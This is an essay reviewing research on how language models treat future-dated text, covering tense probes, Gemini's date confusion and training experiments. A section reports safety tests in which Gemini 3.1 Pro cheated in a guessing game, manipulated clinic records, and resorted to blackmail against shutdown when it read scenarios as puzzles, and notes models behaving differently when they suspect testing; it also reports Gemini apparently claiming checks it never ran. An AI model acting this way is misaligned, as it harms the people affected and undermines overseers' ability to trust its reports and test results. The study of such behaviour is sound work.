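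A model that predicts what a malign superintelligence would write can be dangerous without being superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. They also see a circularity in using a model's predictions of the future to reduce the risk from AI, because the predictions are safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway.

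A story written before the cutoff is less exposed to this problem. Even if it contains a scheming machine, a present-day author wrote the machine's lines, probably to entertain readers rather than to manipulate whoever consults the model. Someone who only wants ideas about 2050 may reasonably accept fiction in exchange for that lower risk.

The protection is incomplete, partly because AI systems already write some of the text on the internet, including stories. Also, if the prompt insists that a full solution to alignment exists today, the model may infer that a hidden superintelligence produced it. Hubinger and colleagues think the model might instead infer that alignment research is further along than it seemed, which would limit how strange the predictions become. They don't say whether predicting the present or the future is safer overall. Predicting the present also makes the model less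 useful, because if no one today could plausibly solve the problem, the model will predict a failed attempt even if it could do better itself.

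## Do models judge future-dated text to be inauthentic?

The fiction reading assumes that a model notices a date after its training cutoff and concludes that somebody made the page up. But a model that ignored the date and wrote about the present out of habit could produce much the same text. As a remedy, stronger evidence that the page is real might change the first model's conclusion, but it would do little for the second, which never considered whether the page was real.

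### Newspaper articles with new dates

Hubinger and colleagues put different dates on excerpts from newspaper articles and asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, whether the excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected those dated after 2022. It rejected some that it had accepted under earlier dates, even when nothing in the text pointed to a particular year.

The results were inconsistent. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections dated to odd-numbered years, when the United States has no midterms, and one about snowy weather in New York dated July.

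The flip between 2050 and 2100 may be noise. If a model rejected any future-dated article 60% of the time, whatever the year, it would reject the 2050 version and accept the 2100 version of about a quarter of the articles (0.6 × 0.4 = 24%). The July snow is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the model wasn't comparing the date with the content. It may just have reacted to an unusual number.

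Based on this test and on GPT-3.5's tendency to use "today" for the actual present, Hubinger and colleagues "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They say the question "definitely bears more study", and their list of open problems includes whether pre-trained models try to predict the future or just write fiction about it.

They don't report how many articles they used, how they worded the question or how often the model rejected each date. With only twenty articles, a rejection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. They also report no comparison with actual fiction and no results from a base model. Text-davinci-002 had already had some assistant training, so a base model might judge the same page differently.

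The word "inauthentic" is also ambiguous because it can mean that a text is fiction or that its date is wrong. A real 2019 article given a 2050 date is misdated, so a model could correctly call it inauthentic without taking it for fiction.

In a much larger test, models' answers depended heavily on the form of the question. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave four recent assistant models 975 news passages one at a time, along with the current date, and asked whether each was fabricated. The models labeled 98% of the fabricated passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. When the question stated that exactly one passage in a group of five was fabricated, the models identified it in 94% of the groups. So a model can have information about authenticity that mostly doesn't show up in its yes-or-no answers. All the genuine passages came from 2026, however,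 so the test can't show how the models would have treated older news.

### The present that grammar implies

van Adrichem and colleagues asked a narrower question and measured it more carefully. In their test with the words "In [year] there", the present implied by a base model's verb tense was about 10 months from its training cutoff on average. An older method, which looks for the month whose documents a model predicts best, was off by 2.7 years on the same 13 models.

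A model could do well on this test just by learning which verb tenses go with which years, without any representation of when its data collection stopped. OLMo 2's developers trained it in two stages on different data, and its implied present moved from 2021 or 2022 after the first stage to 2023 or 2024 after the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of the same data. The counts alone implied a present of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

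In another version, the verb came before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and "The mood is celebratory in 2019". In the six models tested, both sentences became more probable as the year approached the cutoff, then much less probable for years after it. This is consistent with the models predicting that few documents mention later years. The result doesn't show what kind of document they predict when a later year does appear.

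The implied present was much harder to find when the prompt named an event instead of a year. Four OLMo 2 models, two of them base models, mostly chose the past tense even for events after their cutoff, such as the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina. (One prompt was ambiguous because Los Angeles hosted the Summer Olympics in 1984 and will host them again in 2028.) Asking for the latest holder of a title or office didn't reveal the implied present either. The base models gave the answer current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but outdated one 81% of the time.

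The direct question about the current year came in ten versions, and three of those for base models asked for a story, for instance "Write a story. Story: The year is". A story can be set in any year, so some of the scatter in the base models' answers may come from the prompts rather than from uncertainty about the date.

### Trying to move the present

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a new year in the prompt changed the stated year 94.6% of the time but the tense only 1.7% of the time. This finding comes from a single OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, which they had trained to use a year given in its system prompt. The 351 target years ran from 1900 to 2250, but the year implied by the model's tense always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Without the extra training, the same model stated the right year about half the time, and its tense matched the target year in 1.4% of cases.

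Some of the other assistant models were more flexible. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each one matched exactly.

| Model | Stated year | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

In more than half the cases, the largest Qwen model changed its tense to fit, so the 1.7% is not a general limit on what a prompt can do. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the largest Gemma model did worse than the two smaller ones. All of these models are far weaker than the best systems of 2026.

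The team then tried changing the model itself. In one method, they shifted every year in the assistant training data forward or back by a fixed number and retrained the small OLMo 2 model on the result. In another, called *weight editing*, they directly altered a small part of the model's weights to change which tense it associates with each year. The table shows six of the eight target years.

| Target year | Retrained: stated | Retrained: tense | Tense edited: stated | Tense edited: tense |
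|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2023 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2022 | 2223 |

No method reliably changed both the year the model stated and the year implied by its verb tense. One edit brought the implied year within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. A separate edit aimed at the stated year hit every target exactly but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023.

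Retraining looks better for someone who wants a page from 2041, because both years ended up close to the target. However, the team also scored how well the model's tenses fitted the target across all years from 1900 to 2250, and the 2041 model did worse than a model that always gave past and present even odds. It correctly favored the past tense for years before 2040, so most of the error must come from later years, where it must often have strongly preferred "was". A novelist would also write "In 2150 there was", but a sentence opening alone can't show that the model was predicting a novel.

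An assistant that says it is 2035 may therefore still write that "in 2031 there will be" an election. GPT-3.5's use of "today" for the actual present could have the same cause, so it is not necessarily evidence for the misdated reading. A model sincerely trying to write a page from 2035 could make the same mistake if its grammar had not adjusted to the later date.

Tense is also a weak indicator of genre. A novelist would probably write "in 2035 there was", a forecaster writing today "in 2035 there will be", and a reporter writing in 2035 "in 2035 there is". The test counts "is" and "will" together, so it can't distinguish the reporter's genuine page from the forecaster's speculation.

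### What probes can separate

A model's answers and grammar don't show whether it judges future-dated text to be inauthentic, so researchers could look at its internal activity. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activity of OLMo 2 7B that helps control tense. When they copied the model's position along this direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the verb's tense usually changed to match the first year. In the early layers, this also worked with numbers from sums such as "16 * 1850 + 1953", so the direction seems to respond to anything that looks like a year in those layers.

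Probes can also identify when a model learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on new information in six stages. Probes could then distinguish information learned in the first stage from information learned in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for items the probes had not been trained on. A model might use a similar trace to detect that it has learned nothing about the people named on a page from 2035. But this trace records the order of training, which doesn't match calendar dates when developers shuffle their data.

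Unfamiliar names are a problem for any probe meant to detect fiction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes six ways to tell fake from real names using a model's internals. One relies on a feature that responds to names the model doesn't recognize. Another needs only the magnitude of the vector that represents the name before the model processes it. A real person who became famous after the cutoff would probably look fake by both measures. A probe could therefore perfectly separate headlines from before and after the cutoff just by detecting unfamiliar names, which wouldn't show that the model takes the later headlines for fiction. The six methods also show only where the information is, not whether the model uses it.

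Formatting can confound a probe in the same way. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format entirely explained the result. A probe trained on novels and newspapers might learn to detect dialogue and datelines rather than fiction itself.

The most relevant probe for the fiction reading comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained it to tell true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. An early version classified false answers as true when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly, so the probe had probably learned to detect the expected answer instead of the true one. They added opposite-day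 examples to its training to fix this.

They then gave the model the script of a role-play in which an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, the improved probe classified false answers about chakras as true, while its results on basic science questions stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, written at a user's request, had almost no effect. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the role-play conversations.

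This suggests that the model separates the claims of an obvious story from what it represents as fact, but does so less when it is role-playing. Researchers could replace the story with a page dated 2035 and check whether the effect is as small. A small effect would support the idea that the model reads the page as fiction, but a large one would be harder to interpret, because Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play and not to a change in what the model believes. They also warn that a probe may stop measuring the same thing when the context changes.

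*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes of models' internal activity could distinguish human-written from AI-written text, but the models' own answers did not reflect this distinction, either before or after assistant training. No single direction in that activity separated the two for every type of text, because features that marked AI writing in one collection could mark human writing in another. A good test of authenticity would therefore need to use both probes and answers, on several types of text.

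### A better experiment

An improved version of the newspaper test would first separate the effect of a *future* date from the effect of a *wrong* date. Take a model with a cutoff in January 2026 and two sets of real articles, one from 2005 and one from 2019. Show each article once with its true date and once with a date 14 years later. The older articles then carry the date 2019, which is wrong but before the cutoff, and the newer ones carry the date 2033. If $R(a \to b)$ is the share of articles from year $a$ that the model rejects when they carry a date in year $b$, the effect of crossing the cutoff is:

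$$D = \big[R(2019 \to 2033) - R(2019 \to 2019)\big] - \big[R(2005 \to 2019) - R(2005 \to 2005)\big]$$

A value of $D$ near zero would mean that the model rejects old news under a later date, regardless of its training cutoff. The experiment would need up to about 800 articles from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference. It should also include models with different cutoffs. If the cutoff causes the rejections, a model whose data ends in 2022 should start rejecting articles at an earlier date than one whose data ends in 2026.

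The researchers would have to remove other clues to the year. *Frontier models need only one text* tested the effect of changing years to 2026 but left the years in web addresses unchanged. That mattered little in a test of authorship, but in this test a single leftover year could reveal the change.

The two sets of articles should also cover similar topics. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called real entertainment news fake 10 percentage points more often than real hard news. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 9 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment articles in a more serious style made little consistent difference. Telling the model it was an entertainment-news fact-checker roughly halved DeepSeek-V3.2's errors but barely helped GPT-5.2, so an experiment should use several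 wordings of the question.

The question should ask whether a page is (a) a real text from the stated date, (b) a real text with the wrong date, or (c) a story, speculation or parody, rather than whether it is authentic. Sutradhar and Roger used a similar method for names. They prompted a model with "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional", averaging over three wordings and three system prompts. They tested 24 real names, as well as famous fictional names and newly invented ones such as the Ondari River. Measuring probabilities gives more information than a single answer, and the method also works on base models.

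The comparison texts should include stories set in the future, forecasts, and real articles from after the cutoff with their true dates. The real articles are essential because without them, no future-dated page in the experiment would be genuine. The experiment would also need false clues like the July snow, to check whether the model uses dates at all.

For base models, how they continue a page matters more than whether they judge it authentic. Researchers could give the model the opening of each page, let it write several hundred words, hide the dates, and have people sort the results into news, fiction and forecasts. They could also measure the model's *surprise*, or how improbable a text is under the model, in bits per byte. If a date of 2033 lowered the surprise of a story's next paragraph and raised that of a news report's, the date would have shifted the model's predictions towards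 fiction.

Counterfactual prompts need a separate test, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest one where the right answer is known. They would take an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook, change the number of spatial dimensions to seven, and see what a model writes next. It might produce science fiction, repeat the original textbook as if the seven were a mistake, or work out the correct physics. The results would be easy to tell apart because the force between two charges falls with the square of the distance in three dimensions but would fall with the sixth power in seven.

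## Assistants that take real recent events for fiction

When a user pastes this morning's newspaper into a chatbot, the model is wrong if it treats the text as fiction, because the newspaper is a real document from after its training cutoff. Such cases are a good test of the view that a more convincing prompt is enough to make a model treat future-dated text as real. A real newspaper has no invented details for the model to detect, and other newspapers carry the same stories. If a model still takes it for fiction, a more realistic fake document dated 2035 probably won't convince it either.

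### Gemini and the year 2024

The best-documented cases involve Google's Gemini models. In spring 2025, several people on Google's developer forum reported that Gemini 2.5 kept answering that it was still 2024. One user, in the thread *Time craziness from the past*, told the model that it was 29 March 2025 and that Donald Trump was president. The model called this "speculative". When the user shared a screenshot of their phone showing the date, the model dismissed it as "hypothetical".

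Another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, includes the model's written reasoning. When the user said that it was 3 April 2025, the model listed four explanations: the user had made a typo, sincerely believed it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer set to the wrong date. It rated a typo as most likely. All four explanations assume that the date is false, and they are closer to the misdated reading than to the fiction reading.

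In *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, a user working on a news analysis uploaded real pages from NPR, *Time* and Wikipedia about events in early 2025. The model acknowledged that the pages fit the user's stated date of 31 March 2025, but maintained that the real date was 20 June 2024 and cited its failure to open the original NPR link as evidence. It then added the events to the analysis "as if those events have occurred".

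The model also wrote that it had checked the date against the *New York Times* and the Associated Press. It may have invented these checks, since other forum users pointed out that Gemini models in Google's developer tool can't access the web unless the user turns that on. The problem went away when the user signed up for a free trial, so the documents were probably not the deciding factor.

Forum users disagreed about whether putting the date in the system prompt helped. One found that Gemini 2.5 then stated the date correctly and used it to work out how long an experiment had left to run, while another found that the model ignored it. Even a correct answer would not show much, because a model can state the new year and still use verb tenses that fit the old one.

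Andrej Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 in November 2025 is more informative, because the model received similar evidence in two ways. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), Karpathy was testing the model a day before its release and had forgotten to turn on its search tool. He showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results from 2025. The model called them fabricated and pointed out supposed signs of AI manipulation. Once Karpathy turned on search, it looked up the headlines itself and accepted the date.

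A screenshot of search results can contain the same headlines as a live search, but the user controls only the screenshot. The exchange therefore fits Hubinger and colleagues' idea that a model needs another camera rather than a longer prompt. It also shows how extra evidence can backfire. The images were real, so any signs of manipulation the model found were false alarms, and each new image gave it something else to object to. However, this was a single informal exchange, and the live search may have worked partly because it returned more material.

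In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published on 12 February 2026, Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, asked Gemini 3 Pro ordinary questions about current affairs and read the summaries of its reasoning. Live search was not enough to stop the model from taking real events for fiction.

| Question | How the reasoning treated the current information |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | As "alternate reality or satire" |
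| Which language models are at the frontier? | As speculation about "future" models such as GPT-5.2 |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | As a simulated counterfactual, and probably a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | As a fictional setting or a request for predictions |

Despite this, Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer. It correctly named Pete Hegseth as the head of the Department of War. In its reasoning about the vice president, it decided to answer from the search results as "current reality". An assistant can do this without believing the results, just as someone can say who lives at 221B Baker Street without believing that Sherlock Holmes is real. A correct answer about recent news is therefore poor evidence that a model took the news as real.

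The question about the vice president came with a true statement of the current date. The model took this as further evidence of a test because someone had put the date in the prompt. This is the problem of evidence that looks like a prompt, although the evidence in this case was true.

For the question about surprising events, the model considered a wrong system clock, a request for predictions, and "a future model with future data". The last was roughly right, since the model was running long after its training data ended. But the model then assumed the user wanted a forecast written as current news. Kaufman doesn't reproduce the final answer, but a model following such a plan could easily present invented events as fact.

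*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes what may be a similar case. A user of Antigravity, a Google coding tool, let the model add references to a web page about a current war, and every link was dead. The model then wrote that it had thought 2026 was in the future. If it had, inventing sources would make some sense, because real ones could not exist yet. But language models invent links on other subjects too, and they may also invent explanations for what they did.

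### Other assistants and breaking news

Other assistants have denied real events. A gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025. The next day, the X account of the chatbot Perplexity wrote that Kirk was "still alive", according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). In another reply, quoted by PrimeTimer, Perplexity wrote that a video about the shooting discussed a "hypothetical scenario" and a "fictional event".

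Grok, the chatbot built into X, called genuine footage of Charlie Kirk's shooting "edited or staged satire" when replying to posts that contained it, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes another reply, in which Grok noted that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death but still described the video as a meme and apparent satire. The framing tricks are meant to imitate this kind of corroboration, but here real corroboration did not stop Grok from describing the video as satire. By the next morning, Grok's replies acknowledged that Kirk was dead but still mentioned an unrelated "meme video".

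These replies look like examples of the fiction reading, but they are hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows what each system had retrieved. Faked videos and death hoaxes are also common online, so some initial doubt about a shocking clip is reasonable.

The denials of January 2026 probably had a different cause. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that the claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". *Wired* blamed the models' training cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024.

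CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes this. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the center asked it the same question two days after the raid. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blames the automatic system that decides when to search. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computing power on the answer.

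If the Tow Center is right, the models that denied Maduro's capture had never received the news reports, so they hadn't rejected them. A model may call a true claim hypothetical simply because it has no record of the event. Gemini 3 is better evidence that models take real events for fiction, because it had news reports in its context.

Assistants also make the opposite mistake and accept fakes as real. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent five months in 2026 asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT models about claims it was checking, and recorded 39 major errors. In most of them, a model accepted a fake or wrongly captioned image as real. In only about four did a model reject something real, including Grok's denial that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York and two answers in which Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 fire AI-generated.

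Most claims that reach a fact-checker are false, though, so Full Fact's test gave the models far more chances to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. Assistants often rejected real news in Zhang and Stadie's test, which included many genuine passages. Google also objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. These cases all involve models released before July 2026, so they don't show how the newest assistants behave.

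### Where the suspicion comes from

A model whose data ends in 2024 has no information about 2026, and without that gap it would have no reason to take that year's events for fiction. But every model has a cutoff, and not every model reacts as Gemini did. An experiment by Google DeepMind suggests that the difference comes largely from assistant training.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested models on 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. It used the term *date confusion* for any doubt a model expressed, in its reasoning or its answer, that it really was 2026, and counted how often this happened. It then looked for the source of this confusion in *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which developers train a base model to imitate example responses, often written by another model called the teacher.

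The team fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of OLMo 3, an openly documented model that didn't show date confusion. They kept the prompts the same and changed which model had written the responses. They separately varied the 734 cases in which the Gemini or OLMo response mentioned a date.

| Responses used for fine-tuning | Date confusion afterwards |
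|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's on all prompts | Persisted |
| OLMo's on all prompts | Did not persist |
| Gemini's on the 734 date prompts, OLMo's on the rest | Occurred |
| OLMo's on the 734 date prompts, Gemini's on the rest | Did not occur |
| Gemini's, with the 734 date prompts removed | Almost unchanged |

The base model and its cutoff were the same in every row, so stale knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The last two rows show the effects of two possible fixes. Removing the examples that mentioned dates hardly helped, apparently because Gemini's other responses were enough to bring the habit back. Replacing the same 7% of examples with responses from models that handled dates differently did help. This supports the view that the remedy lies in training, although this training taught an assistant how to respond to a date, not how to predict a page from 2035.

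Some people suspect that the habit comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at many tasks, often artificial ones. A model trained largely in made-up offices and codebases might come to treat everything as invented. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only had pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The finished and fine-tuned-only versions behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, including how often they detected that they were being tested. The fine-tuned-only version of Gemini 3 Flash also showed date confusion, so it didn't need its own reinforcement learning to develop the habit, though the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on may have picked it up that way and passed it on.

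A reader of Kaufman's post suggested that another cause might be training against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions to the model in a web page or document. Attackers often try to convince a model of strange things about its situation, so a model trained to resist them might also disbelieve strange news. Gemini 3's accusation that Karpathy was trying to trick it fits this explanation, but nobody appears to have tested the idea.

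Gemini's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test several times, which suggests that the model may have learned to expect tests. Google DeepMind's experiment provides some evidence that this isn't the main cause of the date confusion. The researchers separately varied the responses to 2,327 prompts where either model had mentioned that it might be in a simulation. This affected date confusion no more than they expected from changing that many examples. The 734 date prompts had a much larger effect relative to their number, so the habit seems mostly about dates.

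These results weaken the assistants' mistakes as evidence about base models. If a base model treated every later date as fiction and fine-tuning only made this visible, a model fine-tuned on OLMo's responses should still have shown some date confusion. However, the test counted only doubts stated in the output. The model may have learned from OLMo's responses to summarize a document without comment while still representing it as fiction. The experiment also doesn't show how the base model would have continued a 2026 news report.

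The problem of the source does carry over to a base model, where it is worse because the model can't run a search. A base model could treat a true page as something a person made up, as Gemini did with Karpathy's articles, but it would show this by continuing the page as satire instead of objecting to it.

### When a safety test looks like a story

An assistant that mistakes news for satire usually loses some time. The same kind of mistake matters more in safety testing, where developers use invented situations to learn how a model would behave in real ones. A model that takes a test for a game may be hard to judge, just as shooting somebody in a video game reveals little about how a person would behave with a real gun.

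The usual worry is that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Another 2026 study by Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaved worse. The researchers used three sets of tests:

- In 40 simulated workplaces, doing the assigned job conflicted with acting ethically. In one, a clinic had to pass an audit that required complete patient records, and some of the data was missing.
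- In a guessing game, the model had 15 tries to find a number between 1 and 1,024. The "higher" or "lower" hints were wrong 30% of the time. The model could cheat by opening the file that contained the number, although the instructions told it not to.
- In an invented company, an executive was about to delete the AI, which had found emails revealing his affair. The only way to stop him was blackmail.

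A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and judged whether it clearly treated the situation as simulated or fictional. In the cases where it did, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. The kind of fiction Gemini inferred mattered more. It took fewer unethical actions when its reasoning described a possible safety test, avoided them when its reasoning described a possible trap, and took more when its reasoning treated the situation as a puzzle to solve or a simulation to play along with.

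An honest player will nearly always lose the guessing game. Identifying one number out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, but a hint that is wrong 30% of the time provides at most about 0.12 bits, so fifteen hints provide less than 2 bits. A player who took the game for a puzzle might reasonably conclude that the intended solution involves opening the file. But Gemini often cheated even when the instructions allowed it to give up, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably behaved ethically in all three sets of tests.

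Gemini's reasoning was sometimes contradictory. In one simulated workplace, it identified the situation as "a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data anyway while calling it "an incredibly clever puzzle". The team acknowledges that its results don't show the puzzle interpretation caused the bad behavior. Gemini might already have been inclined to cheat and used the interpretation as a justification. They think this is less likely, partly because most safety tests judge a model by its actions, so an excuse wouldn't help.

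A test result can depend heavily on how the model interprets the test. Suppose a model behaves badly in 5% of situations that it takes to be real, and it takes 40% of the test situations to be real. If it takes the other 60% to be puzzles and cheats in half of them, the test will show bad behavior 32% of the time. If it takes them to be safety tests and behaves perfectly, the test will show bad behavior 2% of the time. The same model could look much more dangerous or somewhat safer than it is.

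Claude seems to err in the second direction. Google DeepMind cites evidence from Anthropic's testing that a Claude Opus model misbehaved less when it mentioned being tested, and more when researchers altered its internal activity to suppress that awareness. Because models can err in either direction, a safety test result is not a reliable upper or lower limit on how often a model will misbehave in real use.

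Making tests more realistic is difficult. Google DeepMind found it very hard to provoke worrying behavior without some drama in the scenario, and drama makes a scenario look invented. The behavior is still a concern even if the model took the test for a puzzle, because real work can look like a puzzle too. Gemini 3 Pro took real news for a simulation while answering ordinary questions. A model that made the same mistake while handling a company's email might decide that its actions had no real consequences.

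The fine-tuning experiment, which also measured how often models resorted to blackmail in a version of the company scenario, suggests that the two habits are at least partly separate. The examples that most influenced blackmail were 540 prompts where a response involved role-play, while those that most influenced date confusion were the ones that mentioned dates. Training a model to accept the current year may therefore do little to stop it from treating a safety test as a story.

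## Tests on models trained only on old text

Nobody can yet check what a model writes about 2035. But if a model's training text ends in 1930, then 1950 is in its future, and researchers can check what it writes about that year against newspapers from the time. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposed building such models to test forecasting and invention. The easier example was a model with data up to 2019, which researchers could question about the pandemic as the evidence came in, and the harder ones had data only up to 1900 or even Roman times.

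### Talkie and TypewriterLM

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose this cutoff because works from before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web pages.

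TypewriterLM is smaller, with 7.24 billion parameters, and its training text ends in 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens for it, about 98% of them from books in Harvard's library (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

Both models exist as base models and as assistants. Turning a model trained on old text into an assistant is awkward because ordinary training conversations are full of modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but later used Claude to judge the replies, which left an early version of talkie answering in lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only replies made of words from a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words. The base versions are more useful for testing the fiction reading because they have had none of this training.

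### Measuring surprise

The main test of these models measures how improbable they find descriptions of later events. Surprise in bits per byte is:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{text})}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{bytes}}$$

In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte, so "Germany invades Poland" is 22 bytes. Suppose a model gives "Germany" a probability of 1/64 as the first word, "invades" 1/1,024 as the second and "Poland" 1/64 as the third. The surprise for each word is 6, 10 and 6 bits respectively, which adds up to 22 bits over 22 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If the third word is instead "Norway", with a probability of 1/4,096, the total is 28 bits, or about 1.27 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens.

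Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Once events have little to do with anything in the training data, later ones may not be much more surprising, so the plateau doesn't mean that talkie can predict events of 2010 as well as those of 1960.

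Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and compared each model's average surprise at events from before and after its cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Before (BPB) | After (BPB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
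| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

For TypewriterLM, the difference makes a typical 80-byte description about 770 million times less probable.

Llama, the modern model in the comparison, has a ratio of 1.42, although Luo and colleagues also report that its surprise stays comparatively flat over time. The two results are compatible because the flat curve shows surprise by decade from 1700 onwards, and almost all of those decades lie before Llama's cutoff. The ratio compares all the events before the cutoff with the 38 events after 2023. Llama has no jump around 1913 or 1930, which is what one would hope for in a control. It may have a jump at 2023, but 38 events are too few to say much about it.

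### What the curves leave open

Luo and colleagues' prompts began with "What do you think about the following event", followed by the description and then the year. The models had to predict the description before any date appeared, so nearly all of the surprise comes from undated text. The experiment therefore can't show how a future date affects a model's reading.

Some of the surprise also comes from new words. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared how well they predicted old and new vocabulary in matching sentences. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words of the period. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. The later terms included "gestapo", which a model trained on old text would find improbable even if it gave another war with Germany a very high probability.

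The style of a prompt also affects accuracy. Luo and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions about everyday life in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, ran the best-controlled test of what a surprise curve measures. The models were trained on Chinese texts from before 1840 and tested on imperial annals that historians compiled after 1911, which describe years on both sides of the cutoff. The main model's surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820.

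Liu then trained two smaller models that were identical except that one also trained on court records and books from the later period, about 2.7% more text. The extra text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two curves separated in the 1820s, when the extra records begin, and hardly differed in earlier decades, so the curve largely depends on which records a model has trained on. But the events after 1840 were about 17% more surprising to a third model, trained only on text up to 1644, than to the 1840 model, although neither had any records of those years. Liu attributes this to the 1840 model's familiarity with the dynasty's official prose.

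Even with perfect controls for vocabulary and style, measuring surprise would not distinguish a model that treats a text as fiction from one that simply did not expect its content. Suppose two models read the heading of a newspaper from 1950 and then an 80-byte sentence of real news. For simplicity, assume the sentence is very improbable unless the page is genuine.

| | Chance that the page is genuine | Chance of the sentence if it is | Overall | Surprise |
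|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1/2 | $2^{-127}$ | $2^{-128}$ | 1.6 BPB |
| Second model | 1/1,024 | $2^{-118}$ | $2^{-128}$ | 1.6 BPB |

The first model treats the page as genuine but predicts 1950 poorly. The second predicts much better, giving the true sentence 512 times the probability that the first does on a genuine page, but it almost always treats the page as something else. As a result, the true sentence has the same surprisal under both models. A better prompt could help the second model a great deal but would hardly help the first.

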